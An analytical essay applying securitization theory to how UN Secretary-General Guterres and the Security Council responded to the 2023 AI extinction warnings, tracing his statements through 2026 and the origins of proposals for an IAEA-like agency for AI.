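# The UN Secretary-General and the Security Council in the 2023 AI Risk Debate

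## What is securitization, and what had been said about AI by June 2023?

In the spring of 2023, many of the scientists and executives who build artificial intelligence (AI) warned publicly that it could wipe out humanity. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded to the warnings in June and spoke in favour of an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material. The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July, and Guterres launched an expert advisory body in October.

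Securitization theory, which comes from international relations, studies how people come to treat something as a threat to survival. It distinguishes between a person who announces an emergency, a person whose agreement the announcer needs, and a person who only repeats the announcement. They are easy to confuse because they may all use much the same words. The distinction matters here because the part the UN played depends on who was claiming what, and to whom. An analyst can use the theory without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

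### The Secretary-General and the Security Council

The Secretary-General and the Security Council have very different powers. The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff. He can give speeches, publish proposals, convene governments and appoint advisers, but no state has to do what he asks. Guterres can therefore declare a danger at any time, but the declaration has no legal consequence, though the UN Charter does let him bring a threat to peace before the Council. The Security Council consists of fifteen states. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council has the main responsibility for international peace and security. It can impose sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions bind all 193 member states. It is slow to act because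 a decision of substance needs nine votes and any permanent member can block it. A Council debate by itself produces national speeches but no common position.

### The Copenhagen School's theory

Securitization theory dates from the last years of the Cold War, when scholars were arguing over whether "security" should cover only military matters or also issues such as poverty and migration. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, trace it to the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen, which is why its founders are called the Copenhagen School. Ole Wæver, a researcher there, worried that if security kept taking in new subjects, it would eventually cover all of politics. He asked instead what turns something into a security problem, and borrowed his answer from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin had noticed that people sometimes use words to do something rather than describe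 it, as when someone gets married by saying "I do." Wæver thought the word "security" worked in a similar way, because an official who calls something a matter of security thereby claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it.

Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built this idea into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A *securitizing actor* declares that a *referent object*, something with a legitimate claim to survive, faces a threat to its existence. The actor also calls for *extraordinary measures*, actions that break or suspend the ordinary rules. This declaration is a *securitizing move*, which is only an attempt at securitization. Floyd (2020), in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, quotes the line central to most of the later argument: "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such." The *audience*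 is whoever the actor has to convince. The 1998 book argues that any order rests on coercion as well as consent, but since nobody can bring about securitization by force alone, the actor has to argue the case to some extent.

Their demanding standard for success required an existential threat, emergency action, and some effect on relations between states (or other units) from breaking free of the rules. Neither alarm nor rule-breaking was enough alone, since alarm could have no effect and people break rules for many reasons.

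Their loosest category is the *functional actor*, someone who significantly influences decisions about security without making the securitizing move or being the thing under threat. Their examples include arms manufacturers and polluting industries. When Floyd asked Buzan by email in 2018 where the term came from, she learned that the three had "pulled" it "out of the air" while writing the book.

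The British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 shows most of these roles. Tony Blair's government was the securitizing actor. The referent object was the safety of Britain and its allies, the threat was Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, and the extraordinary measure was war. Parliament and the public were both audiences. Parliament voted in favour, but Blair failed to persuade the public, as *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) recounts from a study by Paul Roe.

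Wæver and his Copenhagen School colleagues generally preferred that issues stay in ordinary politics, or return to it, rather than be securitized, because people who accept that survival is at stake have less room to argue about anything else. On this view, an international body that declines to securitize AI has not necessarily failed.

### Whether the audience has to accept

The Iraq case leaves open whether Blair had securitized the threat if Parliament agreed and the public did not. As Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde asked only that a claim gain enough "resonance" to serve as a platform for emergency measures, and they offered no way of telling how much resonance it had. A scholar working on trafficking in Central Asia proposed a change in policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, so we would still have to decide how much change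 is enough.

Thierry Balzacq had raised a deeper objection in 2005, summarised in Wertman and Kaunert's *The Audience in Securitization Theory* (2022). If saying "security" works like saying "I do" at a wedding, the speaker creates a new situation by speaking, and the audience's opinion doesn't matter. If the audience has to agree, the outcome depends on persuasion, and speaking is not enough. The Copenhagen School tried to hold both views. Balzacq chose the second and distinguished two kinds of support an audience can give: formal support, from a body with the legal power to authorise the measure, and moral support, from a wider public. In the case of Iraq, Parliament's formal support was sufficient for the invasion, and the public's disapproval did not prevent it, whatever harm it did Blair later.

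Léonard and Kaunert divided the audience further in *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* (2010). They drew on a model of policymaking in which different people judge whether there is a problem, whether a proposed policy would work, and whether it is politically acceptable. They applied the model to a 2003 British proposal to process asylum seekers in transit centres outside the European Union. The proposal failed to persuade fellow politicians, specialists, or the governments and publics of other EU countries. The approach is useful for studying the UN, where a speaker may convince the experts in the room but none of the governments.

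Côté (2016), in *Agents without agency*, compared the theory with 32 case studies and found that they did not match. Theorists had treated the audience as a recipient that says yes or no, but the case studies suggested that audiences actively helped construct the threat. Côté's doctoral thesis, *Social Securitization Theory* (2015), had already described an audience that helps both construct the threat and choose the policy. He still defined the audience firmly, in a passage Floyd quotes, as those with "the capability to authorize the view of the issue presented by the securitizing actor" and to make the resulting security measures legitimate.

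Floyd thinks this gives the audience too much weight. On her account, a securitizing actor warns whoever is causing the threat and promises to protect whoever is under it. Those are the only real addressees, and the actor can go ahead without the consent of either. Her example is the 2014–15 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, where the emergency response continued even though many people in the affected areas opposed it, some of them violently. The example seems to prove less than she needs. It shows that the people under protection could not stop the measures, but the governments and agencies that ordered the measures had evidently agreed to them, and Côté's definition refers to their agreement. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka call such a group the "enabling audience", the one that finally empowers somebody to act.

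Wertman and Kaunert, who also side against Floyd, add a way to identify the relevant audience. An audience counts if the law requires its support, or if the securitizing actor or the audience itself believes that this support is politically necessary. Their scheme is about states, but it applies fairly easily to the UN, with the Charter in place of national law.

Scholars also disagree about whether securitization requires extraordinary measures. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, reports the complaint that securitizing actors in liberal democracies do not always resort to exceptional policies. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite the waiting zones that states have created inside airports, often through ordinary laws. This is a fair objection to the 1998 standard, but a looser standard suits the UN badly. UN officials call many things urgent, and the usual outcome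 is a report, a committee or a conference. If ordinary measures counted, the UN would have securitized most of its agenda. The strict standard is safer, though an analyst who uses it may overlook small changes that add up.

### Three tests for the UN's part

For all these disputes, there is enough common ground to sort what UN organs said and did about AI in 2023 and after.

A UN organ is a securitizing actor if it both asserts in its own voice that AI threatens the survival of something valued and asks for extraordinary measures in response. An official who says that humanity may perish but recommends a study group has made only half of a securitizing move, as has one who asks for emergency controls but reports only that "experts are worried". The theory allows international organisations to be securitizing actors. Sperling and Webber extended it to collectives such as NATO. *Collective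 Securitisation in the EU* (Floyd, 2018) explains that the member states of such collectives keep their sovereignty but together form a formal institution.

An organ counts as an *audience* only if somebody is trying to convince it, its agreement affects what happens next, and it visibly gives or withholds that agreement, for example through a vote, a resolution, money or an explicit refusal. Many scholars accept implicit consent, so requiring a visible sign is fairly strict and could miss acceptance that nobody put into words. Without this requirement, though, an analyst could read silence as agreement or as indifference, whichever suited the argument. The Security Council's assent plainly matters, because states have given it the legal power to authorise action. The Secretary-General's case is less clear, because his approval may carry political weight but no government needs it to act.

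An *amplifier* repeats someone else's threat claim, attributes it to them, and gives it a wider audience or more authority, without demanding extraordinary measures. The term is not one of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's categories. Writers on AI have used the word more loosely. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), for example, describes the print media as a vehicle for "amplifying and legitimizing" talk of security.

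An amplifier differs from a functional actor, although one body could be both. An amplifier has to speak and has to be passing on another's warning, while a polluting company is a functional actor in the 1998 book even if nobody who works there ever mentions danger. Floyd's revised version of the functional actor is closer to an amplifier. She means people who endorse or oppose a securitization on behalf of others once it is under way, including newspapers as "gatekeepers" and well-known "champions" such as Al Gore on climate change. But an amplifier need not endorse anything, since it can say that a warning deserves attention without vouching for its truth. It can also do this long before anybody has taken an emergency measure.

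The roles are not permanent. Floyd remarks that those who request securitization often become its supporters later, and a UN organ can change roles just as easily. The Council might hear a warning as an audience one month and pass a resolution as an actor the next. A Secretary-General might quote the scientists in one sentence and speak for himself in the next. It therefore makes sense to apply the tests to particular statements and decisions before asking what "the UN" as a whole thought.

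### The warnings of spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, issued the earlier of the two main warnings. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March, and the press picked it up a week later. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

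Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed the six-month pause letter, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executive of the AI developer Stability AI. By 21 September, when the Future of Life Institute issued the press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the letter had more than 30,000 signatories.

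The letter comes close to a securitizing move. The signatories asked at once for a drastic measure, a government moratorium on a whole line of research. But they also said that societies had done this before, with human cloning and certain experiments on pathogens, and they set it among ordinary proposals for new regulators, audits and liability rules. They described the threat less starkly than the letter's reputation suggests. They wrote of "profound risks to society and humanity", and put the worst of it as a question, whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter does not use the word "extinction". The institute's later campaign was harder in tone. Its September 2025 statement, with over 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support.

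The blunter warning of 2023 came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. In a single sentence, its signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories that day.

Who signed the statement mattered more than how many people did. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, so the heads of three leading laboratories were warning that the kind of product they were building could cause human extinction. No leader of Meta signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories also came from well beyond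 the United States, and included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Albert Efimov of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence, Kersti Kaljulaid, a former President of Estonia, and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

The argument relied heavily on comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Governments already accept that these are international problems, have set up permanent international bodies for them, and have sometimes taken measures in a crisis that they would never take otherwise. The Center for AI Safety emphasized the comparison with nuclear war. In its press release, it noted that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, later called for international coordination to avoid nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear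 war and that "the same level of effort" was necessary for AI.

The 30 May statement plainly claims that survival is at stake but names no measure. A "global priority" is a request for attention and effort, which a government could grant without breaking any rule. The center's preamble was also modest, presenting the sentence as a way to "open up discussion" and show how many experts shared the worry. The public extinction warnings of that spring, above all this one, therefore fit the Copenhagen definition only in part, since the March letter proposes a drastic measure but makes no plain claim about survival.

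Some scholars apply the concept less strictly. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) treats narratives of existential risk from AI as securitizing moves, but it assumes this without testing it against the warnings themselves. Its evidence is official policy text from the European Union, the United States and China.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw a finer distinction from a close reading of 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and news outlets. They separate a threat logic, in which there is an adversary, urgency and a case for exceptional measures, from a risk logic, in which people take precautions against possible harm through more or less normal regulation. They also find that technical and scientific organisations tend to present AI as a danger to humanity as a whole, a pattern that theorists call macrosecuritization. The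 May statement combines the two logics. Its referent object is humanity as a whole, but "mitigating" and "risk" are the language of managing a hazard. This combination made the statement easy for cautious officials to agree with, but left open what they would be agreeing to.

Neither the March letter nor the May statement was addressed to the UN. The letter's signatories appealed to the laboratories and, if the laboratories did not act, to governments. The statement named no addressee, although Hendrycks said that the problem would "require global action". Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde held that lobbyists and pressure groups could themselves be securitizing actors. Floyd would call the signatories "requesters", people who lack the power to impose emergency measures and ask those who have it to do so. On either description they needed some public authority to respond, and in June Guterres did.

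## Did Guterres himself claim that AI threatens human survival?

Guterres addressed the extinction warnings on 12 June 2023, thirteen days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. He was meeting reporters in New York about a policy brief on hate and lies on digital platforms, and only a few sentences of his opening remarks were about AI. The UN's transcript, Guterres's *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, also includes the questions that followed, which he answered more freely.

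### The press conference of 12 June 2023

Guterres began by calling the alarm over generative AI, which produces text and images, "deafening", and said it was loudest among the developers themselves. "These scientists and experts", he said, had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war", and he added, "We must take those warnings seriously." The UN also published the opening remarks separately, with the same wording, as *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023).

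In this passage the scientists claim that AI threatens humanity. Guterres said only that people should take the claim seriously, which does not commit him to believing it. But he did not repeat the warning exactly. The signatories of the 30 May statement had written that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without saying how large each danger is. Guterres left out pandemics and attributed to the signatories the view that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war. This may have been a speechwriter's shortcut, but the reporters in the room heard a stronger claim than the signatories had made.

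Guterres quickly turned to the damage that digital technology was already doing, from which he said generative AI "must not distract us". He described how online hate and lies were feeding conflict and undermining democracy and public health, ending each sentence with "now". His strongest phrase of the day, "clear and present global threat", referred to these harms, not to AI. He proposed a code of conduct that governments and companies could adopt voluntarily. He also criticised governments that had resorted to "drastic measures", such as blanket internet shutdowns, without any legal basis. He mentioned extraordinary measures, in the Copenhagen School's sense, that morning only to oppose them.

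Edith Lederer of the Associated Press then asked why the UN did not immediately use its power to convene governments, given that 350 leading scientists had signed the letter. Guterres answered that one member state had already announced a summit for that year and that the UN would not compete with it. He said that "a summit must be preceded by serious work" and that he would appoint scientific advisers first. He added that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one.

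James Bays of Al Jazeera noticed that Guterres had been quoting other people and asked for his own assessment. Guterres called the opportunities "immense", especially in health, education and the environment. He said the serious problem was "the possible removal of human agency", adding, "that for me is the central question". He repeated that he took the scientists' testimony seriously but that it should not distract from present harms. He still wanted to do "everything possible" to stop AI from developing in a way that abolishes human agency and "creates a monster that nobody will be able to control".

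The monster is Guterres's own image, and it is the most alarming thing he said about AI that day. It could stand for extinction, since he had just mentioned "catastrophic consequences", but it more probably stands for loss of control. Moments before, he had named human agency as the central question, and in an earlier answer he had appealed for a ban on weapons able to kill "without human agency". On this reading, AI threatens people's power to decide, and their lives only indirectly.

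This does not quite rule out an existential claim, because human agency could itself be the thing whose survival is threatened. To say that something might be completely abolished is to say that its survival is at stake, so Guterres arguably made a survival claim of his own on 12 June, though a different one from the scientists'. However, his claim was about the "future evolution" of AI, and the measures he had in mind were mild. Apart from the weapons ban, he expected "soft law", meaning norms and codes that people could keep revising, because fixed rules for such a fast-moving technology would soon be out of date. He was also a little wary of the people whose warnings he was relaying. He told another reporter that the leaders in AI development were the first to ask for regulation, but that it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean".

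### The Security Council speech of 18 July 2023

Five weeks later, he addressed the Council. Guterres (2023), *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions existential risk in one sentence, near the end of a long list of dangers. He said the creators of generative AI "themselves have warned" of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He then said in his own voice that without action on "these risks", the people in the room would be "derelict in our responsibilities to present and future generations". "These risks" could refer to the whole list or only to the last item, so the sentence shows that he accepted a duty to act, but not how likely he thought extinction was.

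Later in the speech, Guterres described AI as a long-term global risk, a serious description but one that covers many dangers nobody expects to end humanity. He told the Council that the UN Charter's emphasis on protecting succeeding generations gave the organisation a mandate to bring everybody together around "the collective mitigation of long-term global risks", and then added that "AI poses just such a risk". Quoted alone, those last words could be misread as a claim about existential risk. He was also arguing that the UN was the right place to govern AI.

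Even so, the passage goes further than anything in his opening remarks in June. Guterres borrowed the Charter's phrase about succeeding generations, which refers to saving them from war, and so put AI close to the reason for the UN's existence. He had also dropped the warning about distraction. He now said the best approach would deal with existing problems while building the capacity to respond to future ones.

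Guterres's own fears were mostly about what people would do with AI. He said terrorists, criminals or states could use it to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction" and psychological damage "on an unimaginable scale", and that attackers were already using it against critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping operations. He worried about deepfakes and thought generative AI could be "a defining moment for disinformation and hate speech". He was also concerned about malfunctioning systems, and found the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology "deeply alarming". He reminded the Council that six years earlier he had told the General Assembly that AI would affect development, work and the social fabric. He now warned of mass death in his own voice, but still relied on AI developers for the claim of existential risk.

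Most of what Guterres asked for was ordinary diplomacy. He recommended that states write national strategies, negotiate norms for military AI, agree a framework for its use in counter-terrorism, and conclude a treaty by 2026 banning autonomous weapons that operate without human control. He wanted states to accept that humans must always control nuclear weapons, and he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI. He asked the Council for "leadership" towards common measures for transparency, accountability and oversight, and for "a sense of urgency, a global lens, and a learner's mindset". A learner's mindset is an odd request to make in an emergency. He closed by calling for a race to develop AI that would end poverty and cure cancer, whereas the signatories of the March letter had asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems.

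### September and November 2023

Guterres gave his own view of AI when he opened the General Assembly's annual debate on 19 September 2023. He said generative AI held much promise but might also lead the world "across a Rubicon and into more danger than we can control", as quoted in Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA78* (2023). According to The Washington Times (2023), a key message of the speech was that leaders should quickly consider a global organisation like the IAEA.

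Julius Caesar started a civil war by crossing the Rubicon, so the image suggests a step that nobody can take back. It is close to the image of an uncontrollable monster from June. Guterres made this claim himself rather than attributing it to scientists, although he went on to mention developers who shared the concern. But he hedged it with "may", and the idea of more danger than people can control is vague. It might mean the end of humanity, or something like the disorder that social media had already caused, only worse.

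He was more measured on 2 November at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. In Guterres (2023), *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, he described a "wide and growing" gap between AI and its governance, and risks that were "many and varied" and still emerging. He said these risks demanded new solutions, but "they do not demand new principles". The newspaper extract in Daily Tribune's *UN principles and AI safety* (2023) includes his closing request for "a united, sustained, global strategy". In it he also said that various organisations had already written more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI, and that there was broad agreement that people must be able to shut AI systems down.

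To securitize an issue, a speaker has to persuade an audience that the usual rules cannot deal with the danger and that extraordinary measures are needed. In his remark about principles, Guterres in effect told the summit that the rules were sound but that governments had not yet applied them to AI.

| Date in 2023 | What he said about the danger | Whose claim | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
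| 12 June, opening remarks | AI as "an existential threat to humanity" comparable to nuclear war | "Scientists and experts" | Serious attention to the warnings, without neglect of present harms |
| 12 June, answers | AI might abolish human agency and become an uncontrollable "monster" | His own | Expert preparation, flexible norms, a ban on autonomous weapons |
| 18 July | "Potentially catastrophic and existential risks" | AI's "creators" | Action, out of duty to present and future generations |
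| 18 July | AI as a long-term global risk; misuse could cause "horrific levels of death and destruction" | His own | National strategies, talks on military AI, an autonomous weapons treaty by 2026, a new UN body |
| 19 September | "More danger than we can control" | His own | A body akin to the IAEA |
| 2 November | Risks "many and varied", a widening governance gap | His own | A global strategy on existing principles |

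### Whether relaying a warning is a securitizing move

In the table, Guterres fails both parts of the actor test for 2023, though his reference to a monster at least hinted at a survival claim. This result depends on taking attribution at face value, and there is a decent case against doing so.

If raising an alarm is an act, as Wæver held, an official can perform it by repeating someone else's words. Politicians rarely discover threats for themselves. Tony Blair relied on intelligence assessments when he told Parliament about Iraq's weapons, and he is not usually regarded as a mere messenger. The point applies especially to the Secretary-General, who can do little except speak and convene. Guterres chose to bring the scientists' warning to reporters in June, in stronger terms than theirs, and then to the Security Council in July. Both times he went straight on to an obligation, with "We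 must" in June and "derelict" in July. Diplomats could reasonably conclude that he believed the warning and wanted them to believe it.

But the way Guterres relayed the scientists' warning matters. Blair adopted the assessments as his own case and staked his government on them. Guterres passed on the warning in June but talked mostly about disinformation, and he twice told reporters not to let the warning distract them from it. Someone trying to win acceptance of an emergency does not usually tell the audience to look elsewhere. Also, if approval were enough to make someone a securitizing actor, any newspaper that ran a sympathetic editorial on the May statement would become one, and the theory could no longer separate the people who announce an emergency from those who spread the news of it.

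The case against calling Guterres a securitizing actor in 2023 seems stronger, mainly because of what he asked for. Even if "take those warnings seriously" amounted to endorsing the claim that AI threatens human survival, a securitizing actor must also propose breaking or suspending ordinary rules, and he did not. Advisory bodies, codes of conduct and treaties are how the UN normally works, and even a new agency would exist only if governments agreed to it through their usual procedures. The argument that he endorsed the survival claim is stronger for his July speech than for June, since by then he had stopped playing the warning down and had tied AI to the Charter's founding purpose, but he still proposed no exceptional measures.

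### "Existential" in his own voice

Within three months of Bletchley Park, Guterres had stopped attributing the claim to scientists or developers, and the judgement was plainly his own. On 17 January 2024 he told the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, that the world faced "serious, even existential threats" from "runaway climate chaos" and from the runaway development of AI "without guard rails", and that it seemed "powerless to act together" (Guterres, *At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing*).

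The phrase "serious, even existential" is also ambiguous. It covers a range of severity, and because he applied it to climate and AI together, a listener could not tell whether he put both at the extreme end. When he turned to AI specifically, he spoke of "serious unintended consequences", worsening inequality, and companies that pursued profits with "clear disregard" for human rights and privacy. He never explained how AI might threaten human survival. He wanted governments to work urgently with technology companies on risk management frameworks, and he wanted poorer countries to have more access to AI.

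Guterres spoke in Davos again on 22 January 2025. According to the United Nations (2025) news summary, he described a world at risk from "two existential dangers", climate change and unregulated AI. The phrase is the summary writer's and not a quotation, so it is weaker evidence of his wording than the 2024 text. It is consistent with 2024, though, when he also used existential language about AI alongside climate change.

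Guterres's level of alarm varied from speech to speech rather than rising steadily. *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (Mishra, 2025) reports that in September 2025 he told the Council that AI was "no longer a distant horizon" and posed grave risks if governments left it unregulated. At the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, he complained of an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". In those remarks, which the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he also called the speed of the technology's advance "runaway". But on 17 July, at a Chinese government-backed conference in Shanghai, he said AI might be humanity's greatest opportunity of the century, which "could also become one of its greatest risks". In the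 same speech, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (Guterres, 2026), he thanked China for bringing the participants together. A Secretary-General chooses words partly to suit his hosts, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one speech.

### The press conference of 16 September 2026

Guterres made his clearest statement near the end of his time in office, at a press conference six days before world leaders met in New York. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), which reprints the UN's own report, notes that he gave nearly half his remarks to AI. In June 2023, he had raised AI as a preface to another subject. He now said the world faced "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

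Guterres was still citing AI developers in 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), which has the fullest quotations, reports him saying that a growing number of the people building AI were warning that its development was outrunning anyone's understanding of the risks, and that the world must not ignore them. Unlike in 2023, he then stated the three threats himself as fact, without "may" or "could", and used the developers' warnings as support.

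The list makes the word "existential" hard to interpret, because nobody seriously expects inequality to wipe out humanity. Guterres told the Associated Press the next day that leaders must analyse "at least three existential problems". In that interview, carried by AsiaOne as *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks* (2026), inequality appears as a driver of instability and conflict. If "existential" has one meaning across the list, it must mean something like a threat to a tolerable and orderly world. That is much less severe than the threat described in the statement that Hinton, Altman and the others signed in 2023.

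He gave other signs that he meant more than this in the case of AI. At the press conference he said that countries at the frontier of the technology should agree common guardrails, because competing to cut corners on safety might eventually end in "a gigantic disaster at global level" (AsiaOne, *UN chief urges global AI co-operation*, 2026). In his farewell address to the General Assembly on 22 September, he urged rival AI powers to come together "to manage shared existential risks", as the Cold War rivals had done (ABC News, *UN chief says power has polarized the world*, 2026). The risk those rivals shared was nuclear war, so he was now making the comparison that he had attributed to scientists in June 2023. In the same speech, however, he insisted that "the danger is not technology" but technology without accountability.

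### What had changed around him

In 2023 the heads of the leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By September 2026 some of them wanted to slow development. AsiaOne reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed that companies and governments coordinate a slowdown, and that Guterres was referring to this proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had also said in the preceding days that development needed to slow. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join these calls and said that each company had to ensure its own technology was safe.

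The politics had also hardened. That same week, President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a hoax" and attempts to limit the technology part of a "sick conspiracy". At the General Assembly on 22 September he declared that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Moyo, 2026, *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*). Fears of an arms race between the United States and China were growing. A Secretary-General who called runaway AI an existential threat was now contradicting the president of the country that hosts the UN and owed it billions of dollars. In June 2023 the same words would have put him in agreement with most of the industry's leaders and at odds with no major government in particular.

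By then, Guterres could also cite a scientific panel and no longer had to rely on the companies' word. The General Assembly had created the 40-member panel on AI in 2025 at his urging. By July 2026 the panel had warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to a timeline in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, published by the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). Shortly before the General Assembly debate, the panel also issued a brief on the loss of human control.

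Guterres first called AI an existential threat in his own voice at Davos in January 2024, so the events of 2026 cannot explain why he did so. They better explain why he spent so much longer on the subject, and why the question of slowing AI down came up at all.

### The actor test in 2026

By September 2026 Guterres had met the part of the test that concerns survival. He himself called AI an existential threat on at least three occasions within a week, speaking to the people who could act on it. Inequality was on the same list, which gives some reason to think he used the word loosely. But the theory requires only a threat to the survival of something valued, and his comparison with the Cold War suggests that he had the survival of many people in mind.

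There is less evidence that Guterres called for extraordinary measures. He came closest when he discussed pauses in AI development. In remarks quoted by Xinhua, he said that voluntary pauses that were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem. If people believed that AI development should slow when the risks became too great, he said, "we need more than good intentions". One could read this as a hint that he wanted a compulsory, verified, worldwide slowdown, which would be a drastic step. The March 2023 letter had also set verification as a condition, but backed it with a call for a government moratorium, which Guterres did not make. His statement was conditional, and he left it to others to say whether the risks had become too great.

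His concrete requests were modest. He wanted the leading AI countries to exchange information, accept some transparency and set up guardrails, and he told the Associated Press he hoped for what "ideally would be a multilateral mechanism". In the farewell address, according to Moyo, he called for "responsible pacing" of AI development and for a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight. Pacing is a new word for him and arguably a step towards limits on development. But governments would have to negotiate and consent to all of this, much as they did with arms control.

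He also showed no hurry to convene a summit on AI, the one thing he could do on his own authority. When a reporter asked on 16 September whether the coming gathering of 193 member states was the perfect occasion for one, he replied that there was no time to prepare it properly and that a serious summit made "full sense at the right moment". He had given Lederer much the same answer in June 2023. He may well have been right that a badly prepared summit would fail, but people who believe they are in an emergency tend to accept worse preparation.

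On the strict standard, then, Guterres made half of a securitizing move in 2026. An analyst who counted ordinary measures would call him a securitizing actor, but would still hesitate over 2023, when the survival claim came mostly from others. A Secretary-General has no emergency powers over AI companies, but he could still have met the strict standard, because it concerns what he asks for. In the same weeks he was demanding an immediate ceasefire in Ukraine, which he had no means of enforcing. He had also called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons in June 2023, and in his farewell address he was still saying that "killer robots must have no place in our future". He never demanded a prohibition on the AI systems that the extinction warnings described.

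## Why did Guterres suggest an agency like the IAEA, and how would it have worked?

Three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested an IAEA for AI before Guterres did. They published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) three weeks before his press conference of 12 June 2023. They thought it conceivable that AI systems would outperform human experts in most fields within ten years, and that such systems might endanger humanity's existence. The world would therefore probably need "something like an IAEA" to oversee the projects building them.

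Under this proposal, any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources, such as computing power, would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their systems. The three founders suggested that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. They also raised the possibility of a worldwide agreement, backed by the same organisation, to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year. Companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose it.

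Under the proposal by OpenAI's founders, developers below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and individual countries would decide matters such as what an AI system may say. OpenAI was therefore asking for strict control of systems that nobody had yet built and light regulation of the ones it was selling. The founders reasonably argued that applying the same standards to weaker systems would draw attention away from the dangerous ones, but the arrangement also suited their company.

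Altman repeated the idea in Abu Dhabi on 6 June. "We face existential risk," he said, according to Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023). He praised the IAEA as an example of the world agreeing to put guard rails around a very dangerous technology, and said that AI was "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast".

Six days later, Guterres told reporters that OpenAI's chief executive and several other experts had recently joined a meeting of senior UN managers. A CBS reporter mentioned OpenAI's proposal in her question. Guterres probably had that proposal in mind, but he did not credit it and said only that "several sectors" had already discussed the idea.

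Guterres's reasons differed from Altman's, and he put expertise first. When a reporter asked him to describe the agency, he called the IAEA "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". Moments earlier he had complained that the world had not invested enough in public administration, and that governments and international organisations now struggled to compete with technology companies on scientific and technical matters. An agency with its own scientists would narrow that gap. He did not mention extinction or inspections when he described what he liked about the IAEA.

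### Three models by July

By the time he addressed the Security Council on 18 July, Guterres had made the idea broader and vaguer. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he welcomed calls from "some Member States" for a new UN entity, but no longer presented an agency as something he personally favoured. He named the IAEA alongside the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which do quite different work.

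ICAO, a UN agency, sets common standards for international aviation on matters such as pilots' licences and the airworthiness of aircraft. National authorities apply these standards to airlines and manufacturers. ICAO audits how well governments supervise aviation, but it does not send inspectors to ground unsafe aircraft.

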